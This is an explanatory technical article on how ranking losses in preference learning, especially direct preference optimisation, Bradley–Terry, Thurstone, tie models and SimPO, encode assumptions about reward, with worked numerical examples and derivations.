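# What ranking losses assume about reward when models learn from human preferences

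## From human comparisons to a training loss

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write a formula for one. The model receives a *prompt* x, such as a question or an instruction, and produces a *response* y. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response, and a model viewed as this probability distribution is called a *policy*. Training shifts the distribution towards the responses people prefer.

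The *reward* r(x, y), a number for how good response y is to prompt x, links the human judgements to the policy. Nobody observes the reward, so researchers have to infer it from people's choices, which requires a rule for how rewards lead to choices. Every ranking loss (a *loss* is the number that training minimises) contains such a rule, called its *ranking assumption*, and the rule differs between losses.

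The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that follow pretraining on raw text. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the format of an answer. Preference fine-tuning, where ranking losses are used, mostly teaches it style and tastes that are hard to quantify. A newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check.

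### Why compare instead of score

A direct way to learn a reward is to have raters score each response out of ten and fit a model to the scores. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the loss for this, the squared difference between the human score and the predicted reward. They warn that it can work badly because different experts score similar outputs inconsistently, and the model learns that inconsistency too. Comparisons remove at least one source of inconsistency, since a strict rater who takes two marks off everything still puts the same answer first. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

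In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took an average of three to five seconds to judge each pair. The researchers found that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores "in some domains", and equally useful for learning. This claim is fairly modest, and they tested it on short clips rather than longer material such as essays.

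Language models acting as judges show a similar pattern. *MENLO* (2025), a study of native-like quality in 47 languages, had models grade responses on a five-point rubric. Some judges saw one response at a time, along with three graded examples. Others saw two responses to the same prompt side by side, with no examples. On average, the one-at-a-time judges scored 5.5% lower on Macro-F1 (a measure of how well the grades match the correct ones) and 15.1% lower on the study's preference measure. Both groups gave grades, so the side-by-side judges' advantage seems to come from seeing a second response, not from giving a different kind of verdict.

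Scores have some advantages over comparisons. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that a comparison doesn't show absolute quality, since one answer wins even when both are terrible. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that ratings can be cheaper to collect, and that a comparison is easily wasted on what turn out to be the two worst items. Once the top items are known, though, comparisons can be far better for ranking them. Xiao and Zhu also acknowledge that scoring can work where annotation is plentiful, cheap and consistent. The case for comparisons therefore depends on how unreliable people's scales are, and a developer with careful, well-calibrated raters would have less reason to prefer comparisons.

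### What raters hand over

Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A rater can report on them in several ways:

- a pair: A is better than B;
- a best of several: A is the best of the three, with nothing about B against C;
- a full ranking: A, then B, then C;
- graded labels: five stars for A, four for B, one for C, which also indicates how far apart they are.

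Top-k feedback falls between the best of several and the full ranking: the rater orders the best few and leaves the rest unsorted.

Developers often collect the richer forms of feedback and then reduce them to pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, give two examples. For InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, OpenAI had people rank K responses per prompt and converted each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Many academic researchers score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest, so the preferences described as human in a good deal of research come from a model.

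Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that people couldn't compare.

### Turning rewards into probabilities

People also disagree with one another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, the researchers themselves picked the best of four samples and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A rule that the sample with the higher reward always wins could not account for such data. Ranking assumptions therefore give each possible choice a probability, usually with one of two functions.

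The *sigmoid* turns any number into a probability:

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) equals 0.5 at t = 0 and approaches 1 as t grows. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ applied to the *reward gap*, the first response's reward minus the second's, where both responses answer the same prompt. If response A's reward is 1 higher than B's and 2 higher than C's, a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731 and A to C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881.

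For a longer list, the *softmax* converts rewards into choice probabilities. It exponentiates every reward and divides each result by the total. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Under this rule, a rater asked to choose the best of the three picks A, whose reward is 2, about two times in three.

A rule that yields probabilities can be fitted to data using the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rule gives a probability of 0.731 that the rater prefers A to B, the loss is −log 0.731 ≈ 0.313 when the rater chooses A and −log 0.269 ≈ 1.313 when the rater chooses B. Minimising the average loss over many judgements means looking for the rewards that make those judgements most probable.

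### The derivation

None of this involves the policy yet. We can bring it in by working out what the policy would look like if it had been trained perfectly on a known reward.

Developers want high reward, but not at any price. The reward is an estimate, trustworthy only near the kind of response that people judged, and a policy that chases it freely can collapse onto a few odd responses that happen to score well. So they tie the policy to a fixed starting model, the *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model as it stood after instruction fine-tuning. For each prompt they look for the policy π that maximises

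E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from π. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient beta, β, sets the price of moving away.

In the example, let the reference policy give A, B and C a probability of a third each, and let beta be 0.5. A policy identical to the reference has an expected reward of 1 and no penalty, for a total of 1. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 2 and a KL divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.099, so its penalty is half of that and its total is 1.451. The policy with the highest total gives A a probability between a third and 1.

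It has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the best known of these losses, credit the result to earlier work and prove it again:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, and its only role is to make the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response weighted up according to its reward.

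To see why, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Now put this expression for r back into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π, so the policy affects only the second. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_opt.

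With the example's numbers, the weights exp(r / β) are exp(4) ≈ 54.6, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(0) = 1. Z is a third of their sum, about 21.0, and the optimal policy is 0.867 for A, 0.117 for B and 0.016 for C. Its objective is β · log Z ≈ 1.522, which is higher than both 1 and 1.451. With β = 2, the same rewards would give 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, much nearer the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy puts nearly all its probability on A.

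These figures are easy to confuse with the softmax probabilities above. A rater names A as the best with probability 0.665, while the trained model should answer A with probability 0.867. The two probabilities are equal only when beta is 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

The formula for π_opt is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. The rearranged version, with the reward on the left, is more promising. It expresses the reward in terms of two policies, and the probability a language model gives to any particular response can be computed. The only remaining obstacle is the term β · log Z(x), which still contains the sum over all texts.

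That term depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it adds the same constant to the reward of every response to x. Ranking assumptions of the kind described here take no notice of such a constant. In the sigmoid it disappears at once: (r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c) is just r(x, A) − r(x, B). In the softmax, adding c multiplies every exponential by exp(c), top and bottom, and the factor divides out. The unknown Z(x) therefore cancels, and what is left to stand for the reward is the *implicit reward*

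r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

In the example, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.478 for A, −0.522 for B and −1.522 for C. Each is below the true reward by β · log Z, which is 1.522, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C are both still 1.

The last step is to replace π_opt by the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and to take the negative log-likelihood of whatever the raters reported:

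loss = −log P(observed choice or order, given r̂(x, y) for the responses compared)

averaged over the data set. P is the ranking assumption, and each choice of P gives a different loss. For a single pair under the sigmoid rule, the loss is −log σ(r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)). Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero, every pair is a coin toss and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. Suppose raters really do prefer A to B 73.1% of the time. Then the average loss on that pair is lowest when the implicit gap is exactly 1, which is the gap in the optimal policy. Fitting the choices has done the work of maximising the reward, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

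The argument is exact for an idealised policy that can represent any distribution over responses and is trained on unlimited data. A real network trained on a finite set of comparisons only approximates this. The argument also requires the reference policy to give every response some probability, because a response that starts at zero could never gain any.

### What a constant shift leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards which differ only by a prompt-dependent constant produce the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. A developer therefore cannot distinguish them by collecting more comparisons. If an answer to one prompt has a learned reward of 2 and an answer to another prompt has a reward of 1, it does not follow that the first answer is better. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have an average of zero because the data did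 not determine their absolute level.

Doubling all the rewards, however, would widen the gap between A and B from 1 to 2 and raise A's predicted share of the votes from 73.1% to 88.1%. Data can contradict that prediction.

The same algebra shows why absolute scores work poorly in this derivation. The squared-error loss in Xiao and Zhu compares the reward with a fixed target, so there is no second response to subtract, and β · log Z(x) stays in the formula. The term would also remain in a comparison between answers to two different prompts, since each prompt has its own Z. The derivation works because comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undefined, which *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* considers a drawback of comparisons.

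### Two assumptions, not one

That loss combines a definition of the reward, β times the log-ratio of two policies, with a ranking assumption about how rewards translate into choices. Tang and Feng use separate symbols for the two, r for the reward and g for the choice rule, and a developer can change either without changing the other. For example, the method SimPO keeps the sigmoid rule but defines the reward as the log-probability of a response, adjusted for its length. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the log-ratio but substitutes three different ranking assumptions, each of which gives a new loss.

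Any policy that gives every response some probability is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so the formula defining that reward always holds for such a policy. The loss also assumes that human choices follow this reward, and they may not.

A developer who trains an explicit reward model needs only the ranking assumption. Such a model is typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r_φ(x, y), and its loss on a pair is −log σ(r_φ(x, A) − r_φ(x, B)). Because that number is the reward, the developer doesn't have to assume anything about what a policy's probabilities mean. Beta and the reference policy are used later, when a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy against the finished reward model. Both routes work less well if raters do not choose as the sigmoid predicts, but only the direct route is affected if the log-ratio is a poor measure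 of what raters respond to.

### Where the losses come from

The ranking assumptions are older than language models. Psychologists were studying comparative judgement in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in a statistics journal in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Economists developed the softmax rule into a standard model of how shoppers choose among products.

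A second line of work comes from search engines, which rank documents for a query. In the 2000s, researchers in that field developed losses for pairs and for whole lists, including RankNet (2005) and ListMLE (2008). Jin and colleagues draw on these losses by treating the prompt as the query and the possible responses as the documents.

Tang and Feng note that developers have used direct preference optimisation on Llama-3, Meta's open-weight model, and on Zephyr. It remains the usual baseline for newer losses. The ranking assumption also applies outside training. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) collects listeners' votes between pairs of synthetic voices in Indian languages and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them to produce a leaderboard. This model assigns the hidden number to a whole speech system instead of a single response, and it has no policy or beta.

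## The pairwise assumption behind direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the Bradley–Terry model as its ranking assumption. With r_A and r_B for the rewards of responses A and B, the model's sigmoid rule has an equivalent form as a ratio:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) turns the first form into the second. The *odds* of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite. The odds that A beats B are exp(r_A − r_B), so the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*. In the running example, the gap of 1 between A and B makes the odds about 2.72 to 1.

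*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula back to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and collects more than twenty arguments for it. Two of these arguments best show what a developer who uses DPO must assume about raters.

### From a rule about ratios

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If diners choose soup twice as often as salad from a menu of ten dishes, they should also choose soup twice as often when those two are the whole menu. Let p_T(i) be the probability of choosing option i from a full set T. Luce's rule gives the probability of choosing it from any smaller set S that contains it:

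p_S(i) = p_T(i) / (sum of p_T(k) over every k in S)

If each option i has a positive weight w_i proportional to p_T(i), the constant of proportionality cancels, so the probability of choosing i from S is w_i divided by the sum of the weights in S. When S contains only A and B, the probability of choosing A is w_A / (w_A + w_B). Defining the reward as r_i = log w_i then gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

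The softmax probabilities for the three responses were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Without C, A's share of the remaining probability is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731, as before.

Luce's rule is doubtful when options resemble each other. If a menu offers a soup and a salad, adding a nearly identical soup would probably take more customers from the first soup than from the salad, which would change the odds of choosing that soup over the salad. This can't happen when raters see only two responses, so the objection matters more for losses that use longer lists.

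### From noisy impressions

In the other derivation, the rater forms an impression of each response, u_i = r_i + ε_i, where ε_i is random noise, and picks the response with the higher u_i. Economists call this a random utility model. The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the noise.

Suppose the noise terms are independent and each follows a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability that ε is at most t is exp(−exp(−t)). Writing w_i for exp(r_i), the probability that u_i is at most t is exp(−w_i · exp(−t)). To find how often A wins, take the probability density of u_A at a point t, multiply it by the probability that u_B is lower, and integrate over t:

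P(A beats B) = ∫ w_A · exp(−t) · exp(−w_A · exp(−t)) · exp(−w_B · exp(−t)) dt

= w_A / (w_A + w_B) · ∫ (w_A + w_B) · exp(−t) · exp(−(w_A + w_B) · exp(−t)) dt

The remaining integrand is the density of a Gumbel variable with weight w_A + w_B, so it integrates to 1 and leaves w_A / (w_A + w_B) again.

A shorter derivation gives the same result. A wins whenever ε_B − ε_A is less than the reward gap r_A − r_B. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the *logistic distribution*, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid, so A wins with probability σ(r_A − r_B).

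Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument that Thompson and Singh made in 1967 for why impressions might have Gumbel noise. The argument assumes that an impression results from a great many small stimuli. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, the noise is Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, whereas if the average determines it, the noise is normal. Neither is an obvious account of how someone reads two essays, and the simple formula is probably a large part of the Gumbel's appeal.

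### Normal noise: the Thurstone model

Louis Thurstone had already worked out the version with normal noise in 1927. If the impressions of A and B have means μ_A and μ_B and standard deviations s_A and s_B, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the two models as siblings, the logistic and the normal case of one family, and Tang and Feng point out that other noise distributions would give still other choice rules.

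With equal noise, Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are hard to tell apart. If both give A a 0.731 probability of beating B, and B the same probability of beating C, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.891, and Bradley–Terry predicts 0.881. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, it would take roughly 4,000 judgements of A against C to separate the predictions with any confidence.

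Bradley–Terry and Thurstone differ more when one response is much better than the other. At five times the gap between A and B, the worse response wins about 0.7% of the time under Bradley–Terry and about 0.1% under Thurstone. A careless click on an obvious pair therefore adds more to the loss under Thurstone's normal noise and pulls the fitted rewards further. This is a modest practical argument for Bradley–Terry's logistic noise when labels are noisy.

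### What the model commits one to

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response to a prompt has a single reward, which is the same for every rater and does not depend on the response it is compared with. The developer also assumes that the noise in raters' judgements is equally large for every response. The size of this noise sets the unit of reward, so when two responses differ in reward by 1, raters prefer the higher-reward one 73.1% of the time.

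The pairwise preference model also assumes that preferences are transitive. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states that a majority for one response, however slim, implies a higher reward. So if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, A must have a higher reward than C, and most raters must prefer A to C. The model cannot represent cycles, which can appear when a data set mixes people with different tastes.

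The most demanding commitment is that log-odds add along a chain:

log-odds(A beats C) = log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C)

In the example, the reward gap between A and C is 1 + 1 = 2, so the probability that A is preferred to C is σ(2) = 0.881. Someone who had collected votes only on A against B and on B against C, and found 0.731 for both, could calculate this without collecting votes on A against C. Similarly, ten responses form 45 pairs, but nine reward gaps determine all 45 probabilities.

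Preferences can also easily violate this assumption without forming a cycle. Suppose the average rewards are still 2, 1 and 0, but B is a poem, and impressions of it vary far more than impressions of A and C. Under Thurstone's model, with a standard deviation of 3 for B and 1 for the others, A beats B with probability 0.624, B beats C with probability 0.624, and A beats C with probability 0.921. The majority preferences still fit the order A, B, C, but adding the log-odds of the first two comparisons gives a probability of only 0.734 for the third.

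Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences fit Bradley–Terry if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A). For the poem, the sum is 0.507 + 0.507 − 2.461, or about −1.45, so Bradley–Terry does not fit. They also prove that a larger network cannot fix the mismatch, provided the rewards are bounded and no choice is close to certain, because it still gives each response a single number.

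Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such a case the fit finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. For the poem, equal numbers of all three comparisons lead to reward gaps of about 0.85 between neighbours. The predicted probabilities are then 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85, while the true ones are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.92. The average loss is 0.551, and the lowest possible value is 0.533, so a developer watching the loss curve would hardly notice the error.

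When the model is wrong, this weighting makes the rewards depend on which pairs the developer chose to collect. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted gap between A and B is 0.51. Adding comparisons of A with C raises it to 0.85, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

Pukdee and colleagues also found that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if one source writes all the winners and a second, independent source writes all the losers. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first source's probability of writing a given response to the second's. Developers can meet this condition by building synthetic pairs from a strong and a weak model, but the reward they learn measures which model probably wrote a text, and whether that reflects quality depends on the two models.

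Some newer reward models relax the assumptions instead. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a neural network to learn the shape of each response's reward distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models quality as a distribution and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case.

### The loss and its gradient

For a pair in which the rater preferred A to B, leaving out the prompt x, the implicit reward gap is

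g = β · log(π_θ(A) / π_ref(A)) − β · log(π_θ(B) / π_ref(B))

and the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues is −log σ(g).

To see what training does with a pair, differentiate. The derivative of −log σ(g) with respect to g is −σ(−g). The reference policy is fixed, so g changes only through β · (log π_θ(A) − log π_θ(B)), and the chain rule gives

∇loss = −β · σ(−g) · (∇log π_θ(A) − ∇log π_θ(B))

Gradient descent pushes the log-probability of A up relative to that of B, with a force proportional to the weight σ(−g), which is the probability under the current policy's rewards that a rater would prefer B. At the start of training, g is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the policy ranks B above A with a gap of −1, the weight is 0.731. The weight falls to 0.269 at a gap of 1 and is below 0.01 at a gap of 5, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly and by a wide margin have almost no further influence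 on training.

The weight also explains where training stops. Of 1,000 labels on A and B, about 731 favour A and 269 favour B. At a gap of 1, each label for A pulls with weight 0.269 and each label for B pulls the other way with weight 0.731. The total pull in each direction is about 197, so the two cancel. In general, the pulls balance when the gap equals the log-odds of the label probability, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) confirms that under Bradley–Terry this is exactly the true reward gap.

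β determines how far the policy has to move to produce a given reward gap. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to be exp(2), or 7.39, times its value under the reference policy. With β = 2, the factor is only 1.65. The loss constrains only this ratio, and Wills and colleagues note that both responses can lose probability while the ratio improves.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight was necessary. Without it, an objective that raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's could make the model degenerate. This is unsurprising, since log-probability has no lower bound and the unweighted objective keeps pushing the loser's down at constant strength.

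The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's version to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. These results showed that the shortcut worked, but the experiments did not test whether raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Work in 2026 has taken up that question.

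### Ties

Bradley–Terry divides all the probability between "A wins" and "B wins", leaving none for a draw. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, whereas real judges sometimes declare a draw. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated both responses about equally in roughly 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference data set.

Developers often drop tied pairs. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality before running DPO, and the developers of Qwen2 kept only the best and worst of several samples. Christiano and colleagues instead counted a tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the fitted reward gap towards zero. But the fit is then the same whether ten raters all call a tie or split five against five,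 even though raters who call a tie see no difference and those who split may see a large one.

Two extensions from statistics give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α. A then wins with probability σ(r_A − r_B − α), B wins with probability σ(r_B − r_A − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson's 1970 model was designed to preserve Luce's rule for the odds between the two wins. It assigns weights of exp(r_A) to a win for A, exp(r_B) to a win for B and 2ν · exp((r_A + r_B) / 2) to a tie, and each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the total. The constant ν sets how common ties are.

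Chen and colleagues choose the constants so that equal responses tie half the time, which means α = log 3 and ν = 1. With those values, a reward gap of 1 between A and B gives:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | none | 0.269 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |

Among the decided votes, Davidson's model keeps the odds at 2.72 to 1, while Rao–Kupper raises them to 4.35 to 1.

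Either model can replace the sigmoid in DPO. Training on a pair with a clear winner still increases the gap, while training on a pair labelled as a tie moves it towards zero, whether it starts out positive or negative. *TODO* (2024) builds another tie-aware loss on Rao and Kupper's work.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 candidates per sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring translation labelled as the winner, made the results worse. Training on the same pairs with the two tie-aware losses did not cause this drop. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference policy.

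With β = 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave unseen pairs of tied translations implicit reward gaps that averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. Its preferences were nearly certain even though the pairs were close to equal by design, and which side it favoured varied from pair to pair. Under the Rao–Kupper loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3. Leaving ties out of training seems to make a model treat every difference as large.

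The experiments used ties picked by an automatic metric or an earlier DPO model, so they do not show how the losses handle ties that people declare. The ordinary DPO baseline also treated each tie as a win for one response. Counting it as half a win for both would have been fairer and just as easy.

### What the size of a gap means

The label on a pair records only which response was preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) argues that Bradley–Terry therefore describes how probable a preference is but not its extent. The gap between the fitted rewards still varies in size, but its size depends on how much raters agree. The gap is large when nearly all raters prefer the same response and small when they split almost evenly.

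The human study in the DPO paper illustrates this. Two raters agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO summaries with PPO summaries of fairly similar quality, and 87% of the time when comparing PPO's best setting with a clearly worse one. Two people who each independently choose A with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair in a comparison had the same reward gap, 65% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.2 and 87% a gap of about 2.6. The real pairs surely varied, but agreement rose with the difference in quality, as the model predicts.

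A Bradley–Terry reward gap measures how reliably people choose one response over another. It is a decent proxy for how much better that response is only when harder choices are also less important. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, and 98 of 100 raters prefer the clean one. The fitted gap is log 49, or about 3.9. Suppose two other answers give opposite advice on a serious matter, and raters split 60 to 40. That gap is about 0.4. Most people would say the second choice matters more, yet the gap for the spelling mistake is nearly ten times as large.

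Disagreement is also scarce in many data sets. If each pair has a single label, raters cannot disagree about that pair, and only conflicting labels on similar pairs limit its reward gap. When a pair's labels are unanimous and no labels on similar pairs conflict with them, an infinite gap minimises the loss.

A pair also doesn't show whether either response is good, because adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the preference between them unchanged. Nath and colleagues therefore use the scores behind the pairs, which run from 1 to 10 in UltraFeedback. When both responses score at least 7, their loss only raises the probability of the better one. When both score below 4, it only lowers the probability of the worse one, because even the better one is not worth imitating. Plain DPO treats both kinds of pair alike, and a developer needs a graded label for each response to distinguish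 them.

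## The policy as a stand-in for the reward

DPO's reward is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. One common replacement is the log-probability of the response under the policy alone. Another is this log-probability divided by the response's length in *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

### Three definitions of the reward

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a loss built on the averaged version:

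r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π_θ(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The formula contains no reference policy, so β only scales the reward here and no longer ties the policy to anything. Meng and colleagues also subtract a target margin γ from the reward gap, which makes the loss −log σ(r_A − r_B − γ) when the rater preferred A. They recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

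Contrastive preference optimisation, a 2024 method, uses the plain log-probability, β · log π_θ(y | x), and adds a term for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response.

In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the length-averaged log-probability a year before SimPO, but without the sigmoid. Their loss on a pair is max(0, r_B − r_A), which is zero once A scores higher than B. They added a fine-tuning loss on the best response. They left out a margin because they had good results without one and tuning it took time.

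DPO's loss has the same form as SimPO's. Because its reference terms stay constant during training, the loss can be written as −log σ(β · log π_θ(A) − β · log π_θ(B) − m), with m = β · log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)). In this form, a response's score is its plain log-probability, and each pair has its own margin, which is negative whenever the reference policy gives B the higher probability.

Tang and Feng classify SimPO as a Bradley–Terry method with a different reward, but this is exact only when the margin, γ, is zero. When γ is positive, the probabilities of the two verdicts add up to less than one. With equal rewards and γ = 1, each is 0.269, and 0.462 is missing. Meng and colleagues compare the margin to home advantage in sport, but home advantage belongs to a side known before the match, whereas SimPO subtracts γ from the reward of whichever response won. The formula is the same as Rao and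 Kupper's probability of a win, with γ as the threshold, so the missing probability would belong to ties. The margin also widens the gap between the fitted rewards. If 731 of 1,000 raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.65 when γ is 1, compared with 1 when γ is 0.

The derivation from a reward and a KL penalty yields only the log-ratio. The plain log-probability is the special case in which the reference policy gives every possible text the same probability, which is a strange starting point for a language model. No fixed reference policy yields the length-averaged log-probability. Meng and colleagues defend it on the grounds that this average is approximately what guides generation. That is a fair description of beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by this average. It fits ordinary sampling less well, because sampling token by token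 produces each response with its total probability, whatever its length.

### Long responses

Suppose that A has 100 tokens, B has 20, and the rater prefers A. Under the reference policy their log-probabilities are −110 and −20. After some training they are −100 and −21. The three definitions then give these rewards, leaving out SimPO's margin:

| Reward | A | B | Gap | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
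| Log-ratio, β = 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.750 |
| Log-probability, β = 0.1 | −10.0 | −2.1 | −7.9 | 0.0004 |
| Average log-probability, β = 2 | −2.0 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so the plain version scores the longer response much lower. For A to match B, A's log-probability would have to rise from −100 to −21 if B's stayed the same. The typical probability of A's tokens would then rise from 0.37 to 0.81, and text that predictable is likely to be repetitive.

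Meng and colleagues saw this happen when they trained SimPO without dividing by length. The model wrote long, repetitive answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own, the length-corrected win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral 7B model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. A reward that penalises length can still produce long answers because the gradient is strongest on pairs where a long response won. Those pairs start with the largest deficit, and training on them raises the probability of long text in general.

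The log-ratio avoids the initial disadvantage because every token's ratio starts at 1, but it still treats lengths unequally later. With β = 0.1, raising a response's reward by 1 takes a rise of 10 in its log-probability. That is 0.01 per token for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.5 per token for one of 20. Under the length average with β = 2, it takes 0.5 per token at any length. But for two responses of 100 tokens each, a reward gap of 1 then means a difference of 50 in total log-probability, so a vote of 73 to 27 corresponds to a policy that almost never chooses the second response over the first.

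Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under the trained model. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. But the DPO models wrote answers about as long as the SimPO models, or slightly shorter, so this correlation is a poor predictor of answer length.

### Responses that are unlikely under the reference policy

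Under DPO, every implicit reward starts at zero, so a pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5 even if the reference policy almost never writes the winner, A, and often writes the loser, B. Under the other two definitions, an unlikely winner starts with a lower reward than the loser. If the gap is large, the weight starts close to 1, and training pushes hard until the winner has the higher reward.

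SimPO drops the reference policy, so its loss no longer restrains the policy from drifting. To limit drift, Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models, and they measured a reasonably small KL divergence. They concede that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Dropping the reference policy cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

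DPO's relative reward has a consequence that is easy to miss. Taking the closed-form optimum for two responses and dividing one by the other gives

log(π_opt(A) / π_opt(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r_A − r_B) / β

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 shifts the log-probability ratio by 10. If the reference ratio is −12, the reference policy favours B by about 163,000 to 1. The optimal policy then has a ratio of −2, so it still favours B, the worse response, by about 7.4 to 1. Yet its implicit reward gap is exactly 1, which correctly predicts that 73.1% of raters prefer A.

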